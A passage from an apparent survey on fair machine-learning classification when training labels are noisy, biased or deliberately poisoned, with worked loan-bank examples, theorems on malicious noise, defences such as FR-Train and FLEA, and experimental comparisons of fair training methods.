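Those errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the real true positive rates are 80% and 50%, and one in five of the repayers listed under each group belongs to the other. If these mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the measured rates are 74% and 56%, so the measured gap is 18 points instead of 30. According to Wang and colleagues, Lamy and colleagues showed in 2019 that a bank can compensate by tightening the permitted gap in line with the noise. Here, a bank that wanted a real gap of at most 5 points would allow a measured gap of at most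 3. To do this, it must know how often the records list the wrong group.

### Correcting the error count and the fairness test

Wang and colleagues propose to correct for wrong labels before imposing the constraint. Their first method replaces the cost of each recorded error with a value that gives the right cost on average. Let $\epsilon^+$ be the share of a group's positives recorded as negatives and $\epsilon^-$ the share of its negatives recorded as positives. If $\ell(+)$ and $\ell(-)$ are the costs of a decision when the true label is positive or negative, then the corrected cost for someone recorded as positive is

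$$\frac{(1-\epsilon^-)\,\ell(+)-\epsilon^+\,\ell(-)}{1-\epsilon^+-\epsilon^-}$$

With 30% noise in both directions, refusing a recorded repayer counts as 1.75 errors and refusing a recorded defaulter counts as −0.75. Of the people who really repay, 70% are recorded as repayers and 30% as defaulters, so refusing one counts on average as $0.7\times1.75-0.3\times0.75=1$ error. The correction works for any classifier, but the bank must know both noise rates in each group.

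The fairness test needs correcting too, and here the paper contains a mistake. Its Lemma 1 computes the real true positive rate as

$$(1-\epsilon^+)\cdot\text{measured TPR}+\epsilon^+\cdot\text{measured FPR}$$

In the example, this gives 34%, but the real rate is 80%. The proof assumes that knowing the true label doesn't help predict the classifier's decision once the recorded label is known. The noise model implies the reverse, that knowing the recorded label doesn't help once the true label is known. Theorem 3, on the size of hidden unfairness, and the paper's corrected constraints both rely on this lemma. Theorem 1 still holds because it also follows from the correct formula.

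A valid correction solves the formula for the measured true positive rate together with its counterpart for false positives. If a share $a$ of recorded positives and a share $b$ of recorded negatives are really positive, then

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{(1-b)\cdot\text{measured TPR}-(1-a)\cdot\text{measured FPR}}{a-b}$$

For group B, $a$ is 350/800, $b$ is 150/1,200 and the measured false positive rate is 18.75%, so the answer is 80%, which is correct. The bank can work out $a$ and $b$ from the two noise rates and the share of recorded positives. But the result is sensitive to errors in the noise rates. If the bank believed the noise was 25% instead of 30%, it would calculate a true positive rate of 62.5%.

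Their second method, peer loss, needs less information. It rewards a classifier for agreeing with each person's recorded label and penalises it for agreeing with the label of another randomly chosen person. A classifier that approves nearly everyone gains little, because it agrees with random people's labels almost as often as with each person's own. If half of each group is positive, the bank needs only the sum of the two noise rates in each group. Otherwise it also needs the base rates.

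In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues added noise to both groups and tested on correct labels. On Adult, training under equalised odds without any correction gave a gap of 8.4 points and 76.1% accuracy. With the true noise rates, the corrected loss reduced the gap to 1.5 points and raised accuracy to 81.2%, while peer loss gave a gap of 1.2 points and 77.0% accuracy. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the corrected loss increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points. Peer loss reduced it to zero with 70.0% accuracy, but about 70% of those people are good credit risks, so approving everyone would have done equally well. Since the corrected constraints rest on the faulty lemma, the improvements on other datasets don't show that those constraints measure real fairness.

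### Can the bank learn the noise rates from the records?

Wang and colleagues also estimated the noise rates from the noisy data by training a preliminary classifier and looking for labels that contradict its confident predictions. On several datasets this worked about as well as knowing the true rates, but they had added the noise themselves, at random within each group.

Suppose that in real data, even the safest applicants in group B are recorded as repaying only 60% of the time. They may always repay, with 40% of repayers labelled wrongly, or the labels may be correct and nobody in the group is more than 60% likely to repay. We can't determine which explanation is right from the data alone, so we have to assume something about how predictable people are.

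Fogliato and colleagues show that estimates of how many reoffenders escaped arrest depend heavily on the estimator's assumptions. On the COMPAS data, one standard estimator assumes only that some defendants are certain to reoffend. It put the share of white reoffenders who escaped arrest at between 12% and 18%, depending on the model. Another estimator, which assumes that the features determine whether each defendant reoffends, put it at about 55%. Fogliato and colleagues attribute the results to poor models and assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

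### Assuming fairness or modelling the bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, avoid needing to know noise rates by assuming that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness requirement. They also assume that whoever produced the recorded labels stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. Under these assumptions, the records can be weighted so that training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, except that some kinds of people count more than others.

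The method finds the weights by trial. For demographic parity, it trains a classifier and checks whether a group's approval share is too low. If it is, the method increases the weight of that group's recorded positives and trains again. The simple reweighting described earlier instead sets the weights from a ratio in the records.

The second assumption restricts the kind of bias the method can undo. Under demographic parity, it implies that the bias multiplied the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Random flipping violates this condition. In the example with 30% noise, flipping cuts the odds almost in half for the people $h^*$ approves and multiplies them by more than six for the people $h^*$ refuses.

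Jiang and Nachum tested recovery on images of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2 and required classifiers to predict a 2 about 10% of the time, the true share of 2s.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.9% |
| Wrong labels, no constraint | 88.2% |
| Wrong labels, adjustment after training | 89.8% |
| Wrong labels, constraint during training | 94.1% |
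| Wrong labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.2% |

Here a constraint enforced on wrong labels removed about half of the errors, and the weights did better. The constraint helped because it included a fact about the true labels that the noise had not corrupted. Few lenders know the equivalent for their applicants, the share of each group that would repay.

*ProbLog4Fairness*, published in November 2025, models the errors in the labels instead of imposing a fairness constraint. The user describes how the labels went wrong in a short program written in ProbLog, a language for logical rules that hold with given probabilities. For wrong labels, the program needs up to four numbers, the probabilities of a wrongly negative and a wrongly positive label in each group. A neural network predicts the true label, the program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and training compares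 that prediction with the actual recorded label. After training, the user discards the program and keeps the network.

On synthetic data, the method came close to the accuracy of training on correct labels when it had the right probabilities. It kept the real difference between the groups and removed the part that came from bias, whereas the methods that enforced parity removed both. When the true chance of a biased label was 30%, slightly wrong guesses of that chance did little harm.

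The researchers also used the data on 856 school students, in which people's predictions of exam results were biased against boys. Their method predicted the actual results better than the other correction methods, though not as well as a model trained on the actual results. It did better still with a simpler program that assumed no student who failed had been recorded as passing. This may be because the full program had to estimate the chance of that error from only 67 girls and 82 boys who failed.

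A third test used photographs of celebrities, labelled for whether the mouth is slightly open. Labelling mistakes were more common for some kinds of picture, such as blurry ones. Correcting for three such attributes together worked much better than correcting for any one of them, but achieved only part of the improvement that cleaned labels gave.

The method can't learn the probabilities and the classifier together, because different combinations fit the records equally well. The user has to get the probabilities from outside knowledge or from a sample with both correct and biased labels. The researchers calculate that a user needs 184 truly positive people from a group to estimate how often its positives are mislabelled, to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If a quarter of the group's applicants repay, a bank would have to establish the true outcomes of about 740 applicants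 to find that many.

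## What happens when someone corrupts the data on purpose?

The corrections in the last section depend on knowing how the labels went wrong. They offer little protection if someone tries to damage a classifier, for instance by submitting fake loan applications.

The standard model of such an attack is malicious noise, in which an adversary replaces a randomly chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1985, and Konstantinov and Lampert apply it to fair training. They keep $\alpha$ below one half and let the adversary invent features, groups and labels. The adversary also knows the true distribution but can't choose which examples to replace. (In a harsher model called nasty noise, the adversary can choose them too.)

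In Blum and Stangl's model, the bank can trust its true positive rates however severe the bias is. But an adversary who controls only 1% of the records can choose them to distort whichever measurement the bank relies on. One reason to study this worst case is that a method that withstands every such adversary also withstands accidental errors on the same scale.

### Two populations that produce the same records

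Konstantinov and Lampert prove that when an adversary can corrupt the training data, no training method can guarantee the best available mix of accuracy and fairness, even with unlimited data. They construct two populations that need different classifiers and show that the adversary can make the records from both identical.

Suppose the bank has 2,100 records and the adversary replaces 100 of them, so $\alpha$ is 1/21. Each applicant submits one of four types of file. The table shows the 2,000 untouched records under each population. Group B makes up a tenth of each.

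| Type of file | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,750 in group A, all repay | 1,750 in group A, all repay |
| 2 | 150 in group B, all default | 150 in group B, all default |
| 3 | 50 in group B, all repay | 50 in group A, all default |
| 4 | 50 in group A, all default | 50 in group B, all repay |

In population X, the adversary adds 50 false records of type 3 and 50 of type 4, all of which look like records from population Y. In population Y, the adversary adds the same number of each type, but these look like records from population X. In both cases, the bank sees 50 repayers from group B and 50 defaulters from group A for each of the two types.

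The bank must choose between two classifiers that use an applicant's file but not their group. Both approve type 1 and refuse type 2, but one also approves type 3 and the other type 4. In population X, the classifier that approves type 3 makes no errors and approves 97% of group A and 25% of group B. The one that approves type 4 misclassifies 5% of applicants and approves all of group A and none of group B. In population Y, the two classifiers' results are swapped. Since the records are the same in both populations, any way of choosing must pick the wrong classifier at least half the time in at least one population.

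Theorem 1 generalises this. For any $\alpha$ below one half and any share $r$ of the smaller group, there is a class of classifiers on which every training method can fail. For some population and some adversary, with probability at least one half, the method returns a classifier that is worse than another in the class by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},\;2r(1-r)\right\} \text{ in error rate} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2r(1-r)(1-\alpha)},\;1\right\} \text{ in the gap in approval shares.}$$

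In the example, these come to 5 and 28 percentage points, which are exactly the differences between the two classifiers. The unavoidable error depends mainly on $\alpha$, but the unavoidable unfairness grows as the smaller group shrinks.

Theorem 2 gives a similar result for equal opportunity. Write $r^+$ for the share of the whole population who are positives from the group with fewer positives. As long as $\alpha$ is small enough, the extra gap in true positive rates is at least

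$$\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)\,r^+}$$

Suppose group B makes up 5% of the population and a quarter of its members repay. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can then force an extra gap of about 11 percentage points in approval rates or 40 percentage points in true positive rates.

These theorems show that some classes of classifier are this exposed, so no method can guarantee better results on every class. They don't show that every bank is this exposed. If the class includes the rule that refuses everyone, a bank can always be perfectly fair by using that rule, although it would then make no loans.

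### How close can a training method get?

Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that fairly simple methods do about as well as the theorems allow. One method minimises the recorded error plus $\lambda$ times the recorded gap in approval shares, where $\lambda$ says how much the bank cares about fairness. With enough data, the true value of this total exceeds the lowest possible value by at most about

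$$3\alpha+\lambda\,\frac{4\alpha}{r/3+\alpha}$$

Like the lower bound, this upper bound grows in proportion to $\alpha$, or to $\alpha/r$ for the fairness part. The same holds for equal opportunity with $r^+$ in place of $r$. But the bounds match only up to large constant factors. With 1% corruption and two groups of equal size, the lower bound on the extra gap is 2 points and the fairness part of the upper bound is 23 points. If group B makes up only 5% of the population, the upper bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

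Another method keeps only classifiers whose recorded error and recorded gap are both close to the lowest available. If one classifier in the class is best on both counts, this method limits the extra error to about $6\alpha$ and the extra gap to a multiple of $\alpha/r$. But the bank has to know $\alpha$ and $r$, which it might learn by having a trusted party check a random sample of the records.

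### Unfairness that leaves accuracy untouched

An adversary can also cause unfairness without reducing accuracy. In a modified version of the example, everyone with a type 3 or type 4 file repays. In population X, type 3 applicants belong to group B and type 4 applicants to group A, and in population Y the groups are swapped. The adversary adds genuine-looking records of applicants who repay, but lists them under the wrong group.

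Each of the bank's two classifiers wrongly refuses 50 of the 2,000 real applicants, so they are equally accurate in both populations. But in population X, approving type 3 gives true positive rates of 97% in group A and 100% in group B, while approving type 4 gives 100% in group A and 0% in group B. The bank can't tell from its records which of these outcomes it is choosing.

Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 3 shows that an adversary can force an extra gap in approval shares of at least $\alpha/(2r)$, up to 100 points, while the classifier remains as accurate as any in its class. Theorem 4 gives a corresponding bound for equal opportunity. That bound falls to zero when both groups contain equally many positives, but the two suspect that this comes from their proof rather than from the problem. They consider such attacks especially worrying when privacy rules keep people's group out of the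 deployed system, since the gap may then go unnoticed for a long time.

### Why small groups are the weak point

The same number of false records changes a small group's measured rates much more than a large group's. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, show that an adversary can change the share of a group that a fixed classifier appears to approve by at most

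$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r+\alpha}$$

where $r$ is that group's share of the population. Take 10,000 records and let the adversary replace 100 of them. If the group makes up 5% of the population, about 495 of its real records remain. Adding 100 false ones brings the total to 595, and 100 out of 595 is 17%. In a group that makes up half the population, the false records are 100 out of 5,050, or 2%.

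The limit is higher for the true positive rate because it is calculated from only the group's positives, not the whole group. The last column assumes that a quarter of the group repays.

| Group's share of the population | Largest change in measured approval share | Largest change in measured true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 7 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 17 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 29 points |
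| 5% | 17 points | 45 points |
| 1% | 50 points | 80 points |

The adversary reaches these limits only if the classifier approves nobody or everybody in the group. If the classifier approves half of a group that makes up 5% of the population, 100 false approvals raise the group's measured approval rate from 50% to 58%.

### Random decisions as a defence

Konstantinov and Lampert require the training method to return a classifier from a given class. If the bank must also satisfy a fairness constraint exactly on its records, this requirement can force it to use a much worse classifier. Suppose the class contains only a good classifier and a rule that refuses everyone. A few false records can make the good classifier look slightly unfair, and then only the rule that refuses everyone satisfies the constraint.

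The theorems above give an accuracy loss of order $\alpha$ (a fixed multiple of $\alpha$), and only the unfairness can be constant, meaning that it doesn't shrink as $\alpha$ does. Blum and colleagues instead describe Konstantinov and Lampert as having proved a constant loss of accuracy. Such a loss does arise when the bank enforces the constraint exactly, as in this example.

Blum and colleagues avoid it by letting the bank make some decisions at random. The bank may take any classifier in the class and build another that follows it with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, the new classifier ignores the file and approves the applicant with probability $q$. The bank may choose $p$ and $q$ separately for each group. Blum and colleagues compare the result with the most accurate classifier in the class that is fair on the true population, which they assume exists. In this section, $h^*$ means that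 classifier.

For demographic parity, suppose $h^*$ approves half of each group and the adversary has raised its measured approval rate in group B to 58%. The bank can bring the measured rate back to 50% by randomly refusing 14% of the people in group B whom $h^*$ would approve. This changes the decision for 7% of group B, which makes up 5% of the population, so it affects 0.36% of all applicants.

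The repair reduces accuracy only slightly because the adversary can severely distort a group's rate only if the group is small, and correcting a small group's rate affects few people. Multiplying the distortion bound by $r$ gives less than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ for any group size. Demographic parity therefore reduces accuracy by at most order $\alpha$. Kearns and Li had already shown that a loss of this order is unavoidable even without a fairness constraint.

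### Why equal opportunity costs more

Under equal opportunity, the same repair can reduce accuracy much more. Suppose half of each group repays, $h^*$ makes no errors, and group B makes up 10% of the population. The adversary replaces 100 of 10,000 records with fake records of repayers in group B that look exactly like those of the group's defaulters.

Group B's records now contain 495 real repayers and 100 false ones. $h^*$ approves only the real ones, so its measured true positive rate is 83%, compared with 100% in group A. To raise group B's rate to 100%, the bank must approve the 100 false repayers, which means approving every real defaulter in group B as well. Blum and colleagues compare undoing such a change to finding a "needle in a haystack", because the bank would have to identify the corrupted records. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because any approval in the group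 counts towards the approval share.

The bank could instead refuse 17% of the good applicants in group A. The next table shows the loss from each repair on the true population, with 1% corruption and the same kind of attack.

| Group B's share of the population | Extra errors from approving all of group B | Extra errors from refusing good applicants in group A |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |
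| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 1% |

The worst case occurs when group B's share is around $\sqrt{\alpha}$, here 10%. If the group is tiny, even bad decisions about all of it add little to the bank's overall error, and if it is large, the adversary can hardly change its measured rate.

Blum and colleagues prove that the loss is of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and that no classifier, randomised or not, can guarantee less. The upper bound assumes that positives make up at least some fixed fraction of each group. Because of the square root, the loss shrinks more slowly than the adversary's share. In this construction, if the adversary's share fell from 1% to 0.01%, and group B's share fell with it from 10% to 1%, the loss would fall only from 5% to 0.5%.

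### Duplicated records

Some fairness constraints let an adversary who controls only a few records ruin the classifier completely. Suppose group B makes up 1% of the population and the adversary also controls 1% of the records. For each person in group B, the adversary adds a copy with the opposite label. Each file in group B is now labelled as a repayer's as often as a defaulter's, so the bank cannot use the records to tell the group's repayers from its defaulters.

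Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. In the corrupted records, this share is 50% in group B no matter whom the bank approves, so exactly half of those it approves in group A must repay too. The bank can't avoid this by refusing everyone in group B, because the definition requires it to approve at least one person in each group. If half of group A repays, the bank then misclassifies half of group A. Refusing everyone in group A would misclassify the half who repay, and approving equal numbers of repayers and defaulters removes as many errors as it adds.

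The attack also works against equalised odds. It makes the measured true positive rate in group B always equal the measured false positive rate. The bank must therefore approve repayers and defaulters equally often in group A too, and it again misclassifies half of that group.

The bank can satisfy equal opportunity by approving everyone in group B, which brings that group's true positive rate to 100%, and using $h^*$ in group A, if $h^*$ approves every repayer there. This lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. Equalised odds rules out this strategy because approving everyone also raises group B's false positive rate to 100%.

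The attack weakens if group B is larger than the adversary's share of the data. Suppose $h^*$ is again a perfect predictor and group B makes up 5% of the population. With 100 false records, split evenly between false repayers and false defaulters, the adversary can lower group B's true positive rate to 83% and raise its false positive rate to 17%. The bank must then misclassify about 17% of group A to satisfy equalised odds. If the groups are the same size, it must misclassify only 2% of group A.

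These results nearly reverse the order of the constraints from the earlier discussion of missing positives.

| | Recovery when positives are missing | Worst-case loss of accuracy under malicious noise |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | No | Order $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if the inequalities hold | Order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same inequalities | Constant |

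An adversary can distort both of the rates that equalised odds compares, which missing positives cannot do. To satisfy equalised odds, the bank then has to reproduce the distortion in the larger group.

The loss depends heavily on this link between groups, which calibration doesn't impose. A calibrated classifier gives each applicant a probability of repaying, and among people in either group who receive a 60% score, 60% repay. The bank can correct the scores in each group separately, so corrupted records in group B needn't affect group A, and the loss is of order $\alpha$. Blum and colleagues also consider a stricter version that restores the link by requiring equal shares of the two groups to receive each score, and the loss becomes constant again.

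### Accuracy in one place, fairness in another

Blum and colleagues measure accuracy on the true population but require the classifier to satisfy the fairness constraint only on the corrupted records. In the demographic parity example, the bank's random refusals equalise the approval rates in those records. In the true population, the bank approves 50% of group A and 43% of group B, whereas $h^*$ would have approved 50% of each. The adversary has used the fairness constraint to create a real disparity, with little loss of accuracy.

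Unlike Blum and Stangl's theorem for systematic bias, the guarantees also don't show that a constraint can undo the corruption. Under malicious noise, ordinary training already limits the loss to order $\alpha$. Demographic parity and calibration preserve that order, and the other constraints make it worse. Blum and colleagues suggest studying an adversary of intermediate strength, which could connect the two sets of results.

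A different kind of fairness condition does improve the worst case. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) studies how much randomness helps against adversaries without imposing the usual constraints. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants have identical files, and either all of them would repay or none would. An adversary who can change 100 labels makes half of them look like repayers. If the bank approves or refuses all 200, it may be wrong about every one, but if it approves each with probability one half, it is wrong about only 100 on average in either case.

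Blanc proves that randomness halves the best guaranteed error, from $2\alpha$ to $\alpha$ when the adversary changes only labels, and from $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ to half of that under malicious noise. When only labels change, achieving this lower error is equivalent to satisfying multiaccuracy, a condition from fairness research. Applied to groups, multiaccuracy requires each group's average predicted probability of a positive to match its recorded share of positives. Blanc's equivalence applies the condition to every rule in the class, not just to a few groups. Unlike demographic parity or equalised odds, multiaccuracy doesn't require the groups to resemble each other.

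### Attacks and defences in practice

Konstantinov and Lampert cite experiments by Solans and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Mehrabi and colleagues in which poisoned data severely damaged fair training methods. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports an attack that made four kinds of classifier less fair while maintaining their overall performance. The paper does not test the attack on classifiers trained for fairness, but leaves this to future work.

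*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show how a constraint can amplify an attack. Five men and five women apply for loans, and the bank sets a single cut-off. On correct data, an unconstrained cut-off makes no mistakes, and one that satisfies demographic parity is 80% accurate. If someone changes the labels of two men from repaying to defaulting, the unconstrained cut-off's accuracy falls to 90% and the fair one's to 60%. Roh and colleagues explain that fair training treats the false labels as more bias to correct.

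Their defence, FR-Train, uses a small set of trusted records. One auxiliary model learns to predict people's groups from the classifier's decisions. Another learns to distinguish the training records, labelled with those decisions, from the trusted records. The classifier learns to make both tasks difficult, and training gives more weight to examples that resemble the trusted ones.

Roh and colleagues tested it on the COMPAS and Adult datasets after flipping the labels on 10% of the training data, all from one group. The table shows accuracy on clean test data.

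| Training method | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, poisoned | Adult, clean | Adult, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 67.4% | 63.1% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Fairness penalty | 68.2% | 61.2% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 68.0% | 57.0% | 76.7% | 56.3% |
| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 67.1% | 67.1% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| FR-Train | 67.6% | 67.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |

The attack greatly worsened the results of adversarial debiasing, which uses the group-guessing model without the trusted records. But fair training did not always make the attack more damaging. On Adult, training with the fairness penalty lost slightly less accuracy than unconstrained training, although its decisions became less fair. FR-Train's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Over ten runs on the poisoned data, its accuracy averaged 65.3% on COMPAS and 79.6% on Adult, so on COMPAS it was less accurate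 than Jiang and Nachum's weights.

The trusted records amounted to 5% of the training data, and their labels came from paid online workers who guessed each person's outcome from the features. The guesses were only about as accurate as a trained model, which was right 66% of the time on COMPAS. But using the actual outcomes instead barely changed FR-Train's accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that the experiments cover specific attacks on accuracy, so they don't show that FR-Train would withstand an attack on fairness.

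*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) proves a stronger guarantee for data that comes from several sources, such as a bank's branches, provided more than half of the sources are clean. The method measures how much each pair of sources could differ in their estimates of a classifier's accuracy and fairness, and how much their group proportions differ. It then discards sources that don't resemble enough of the others.

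If two of five branches are corrupted, each clean branch resembles three branches, counting itself. A harmfully corrupted branch can resemble at most two, itself and the other corrupted branch. The bank therefore finds each branch's third-smallest difference, counting its zero difference from itself, and keeps the three branches with the lowest values. A corrupted branch might still get through, but only if its changes are too small to do much harm. With enough data from each branch, the remaining records give nearly correct error rates and fairness measurements for every classifier, even though the adversary controlled 40% of the original data.

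This doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the adversary can't alter the clean branches' data. If the bank merged all the records before training without recording which branch each came from, it would lose the guarantee. Iofinova and colleagues also allow the clean sources to differ somewhat, but the guarantee weakens as the differences grow. A branch that serves an unusual population might look corrupted when it isn't.

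In collaborative training, participants contribute to a shared model. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on such a system that increased disparity by 90%. An existing fairness-aware method failed to contain the attack. The paper proposes combining the contributions using a rule that limits each participant's influence on the shared model's fairness.

Defences that discard unusual records can also harm the groups that fairness methods are meant to protect. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied methods that help small groups by giving more weight to examples a model finds difficult. These methods often gave more weight to poisoned images too, and in one case the attack's success rate rose from zero to over 97%. A defence that removed suspicious images also removed genuine ones from small groups, and accuracy in the worst-off group fell from 55% to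 41%. When the two were combined, a defence strict enough to stop the attack still removed too many genuine minority examples, while a more lenient one left in poisoned images, which the other method then gave more weight.

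## What have experiments found?

Checking whether a fairness constraint improved accuracy on the true population requires true labels, but most datasets contain only what somebody observed or decided. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on algorithmic fairness often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Most researchers therefore add the bias themselves. They set aside part of a dataset for testing, delete or relabel some of group B's records in the rest, train classifiers on the altered records, and test them on the unaltered part.

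How much a fairness method appears to help also depends on the data used to score it. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, present software for adding bias to data. In a demonstration, they deleted more and more of one group's training examples and applied a method that removes correlations between people's group and their other features. The method seemed to help more as the bias grew when it was scored on data with the same bias, but it hardly improved accuracy on unaltered data.

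### The limits of planted bias

The untouched part of a dataset keeps any errors that were in the original. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group B would repay, but the original data list 100 of those 500 as defaulters. A perfect classifier then scores 90% accuracy on the untouched records, while one that copies the error scores 100%. The COMPAS data have this weakness because their labels come from arrests. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, which uses COMPAS among other datasets, calls its test data "unbiased" only in the sense that they are random samples of the original.

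Researchers also choose the form of the bias they plant. They usually delete or relabel records at random within each combination of group and label, and this randomness keeps the measured true positive rate correct. Real errors often depend on people's features, so in this respect tests with planted bias are too easy.

Adding bias to real data makes the test too hard in one respect, because the original differences between the groups remain. In the Adult census data, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. In COMPAS, 61% of white defendants and 48% of black defendants have no recorded reoffence. The best classifier for such data probably violates equal opportunity even before researchers add bias. If it does, a search limited to classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity cannot recover it exactly.

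Datasets with two sets of labels avoid some of these problems, but few exist. Lenders and Calders built the one on school students described earlier, where fairer models predicted the actual exam results more accurately.

### Synthetic data that meet the theorem's conditions

In 2019, Wick and colleagues generated their own data, which let them control how alike the groups were. According to Favier and colleagues, they started with data in which both groups had the same share of positives, then introduced wrong labels or removed examples, and scored classifiers on the unbiased version. The experiment was an early demonstration that some fairness interventions can make a classifier both fairer and more accurate.

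Akpinar and colleagues tested Blum and Stangl's theorem more directly. They gave each person three random numerical features and used a different linear rule for each group as $h^*$. Group B made up a fifth of the population, $h^*$ approved about half of each group, and the noise rate was 0.4. They deleted varying shares of group B's positives, in some cases 90% or more. They then trained a logistic regression (a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability) under equalised odds, and repeated the experiment 50 times.

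Their statement of the theorem omits the term for group B's negatives, so the condition can never be violated. But their settings also satisfy the correct version. The left side of Blum and Stangl's first inequality is $0.08+0.12\,\beta_{POS}$, which is always positive, so with unlimited data the constraint should recover $h^*$ at every level of bias.

The table shows how often the constrained classifier agreed with $h^*$ on untouched data, averaged over the levels of bias. At this noise rate, each disagreement adds 0.2 errors on average, which gives the last column.

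| Training examples | Agreement with $h^*$ | Extra errors on the true population |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | 3.3 points |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | 1.2 points |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | 0.4 points |

The theorem's prediction nearly held, but only with a lot of data for a seven-parameter model. With 300 examples, the constraint could easily do more harm than the bias. A classifier that classified everyone in group A correctly and rejected everyone in group B would agree with $h^*$ on 90% of people.

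Small samples fail because they can leave too few positives in group B to measure the true positive rate precisely. Of 300 people, about 60 belong to group B, and about 30 of those are positives. If nine in ten of these positives are missing, three remain, and the measured true positive rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In that setting, the constrained classifier agreed with $h^*$ on only about 64% of group B.

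With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained classifier was still closer to $h^*$ than the constrained one when no more than 20% of group B's positives were missing. The theory partly explains this. With unlimited data and an exact search, ordinary training would recover $h^*$ here as long as at least two thirds of the positives remained, so a constraint has little to correct when the bias is mild. Logistic regression can move away from $h^*$ when fewer positives are missing, because it minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors. With 30,000 examples, the constrained classifier did better at almost every level of bias.

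Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the theorem may not be much use in practice, where samples are often small or the bias mild. Their warning seems fair, but a noise rate of 0.4 is a hard case, because even $h^*$ is wrong about two people in five and any method needs many examples to find it. A bank with more predictable applicants might need far fewer examples.

Maity and colleagues also simulated data for which the best classifier was fair, and they found a similar result. So the constraint improves accuracy when researchers build the theorem's assumptions into the data and supply enough examples.

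### Breaking one condition at a time

Akpinar and colleagues changed the simulated population but kept 30,000 training examples. In one test, $h^*$ approved 80% of group A and still half of group B, and 40% of group B's positives were missing. The constrained classifier agreed with $h^*$ on 42% of group B, compared with the 50% that approving everyone would have given.

In this population, $h^*$ has a true positive rate of about 86% in group A and 60% in group B, so equalised odds rules it out. Most of the recorded errors come from group A, and distorting the decisions about group B satisfies the constraint with the smallest increase in recorded error.

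A smaller difference in approval rates did less damage. When $h^*$ approved 30% of group A and 50% of group B, agreement stayed high as long as few positives were missing. Akpinar and colleagues suspect this was because the search, which did not enforce the constraint exactly, accepted a slight violation in return for better accuracy.

They also removed people from group B regardless of their label. When they removed 99% of the group, leaving about 60 of roughly 6,000 people, agreement in group B fell to 69%. Blum and Stangl's theorem covers this kind of loss, so the failure reflects the small sample size.

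Unequal noise caused a different failure. Akpinar and colleagues kept the noise rate at 40% in group A and varied it from 0% to 45% in group B. The further apart the rates were, the less the constrained classifier agreed with $h^*$ in group B. Unequal noise rates give $h^*$ unequal true positive rates, so $h^*$ violates the fairness constraint.

This experiment doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl, who had already shown that equalised odds can't correct wrong labels. Their positive result for wrong labels covers equal opportunity with errors in one direction only, a combination Akpinar and colleagues did not test.

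Missing features were less of a problem. When the researchers replaced one feature with zero for some people in group B, agreement with $h^*$ mostly stayed above 95%. It fell to 63.5% only when the feature was zero for the whole group. This feature was the most informative of group B's three. A rule that combined the other two perfectly would agree with $h^*$ on about 63% of the group, so the constraint probably did as well as possible without the missing feature.

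### Nine fair training methods on standard datasets

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added Blum and Stangl's biases to a synthetic dataset and four real ones: Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a bank telemarketing dataset. They kept between 10% and 100% of group B's positives and of its negatives, in every combination, which gave 100 settings. In ten further settings, they relabelled up to 90% of group B's positives as negatives. They trained nine fair methods in each setting, scored them on untouched data, and repeated the procedure five times.

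Many of the fairness methods were unstable. When the training data had little bias, most were fairer but somewhat less accurate, as expected. As the bias grew, several became both less accurate and less fair than plain logistic regression trained on the original data. Plain logistic regression trained on the biased data was relatively stable, and often fairer than many of the fairness methods.

Three methods proved robust: Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's weighting method, and exponentiated gradient. Exponentiated gradient repeatedly adjusts the penalty for unfairness and retrains the classifier, then chooses at random among the resulting classifiers.

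Exponentiated gradient is the closest of the three to the constrained training in Blum and Stangl's theorem. Its deterministic version, grid search, was very unstable, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may help when data are biased. Akpinar and colleagues used grid search to enforce equalised odds in the earlier simulation, so some of the failures they found on small samples may be due to the search rather than the constraint.

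A classifier can be perfectly stable without being accurate, for example by refusing everyone, so Sharma and colleagues also averaged each method's error rate over the 100 settings with missing records. Ordinary training was often among the three most accurate methods. So on these datasets, fair training did not generally produce the gain in accuracy expected from the theorem.

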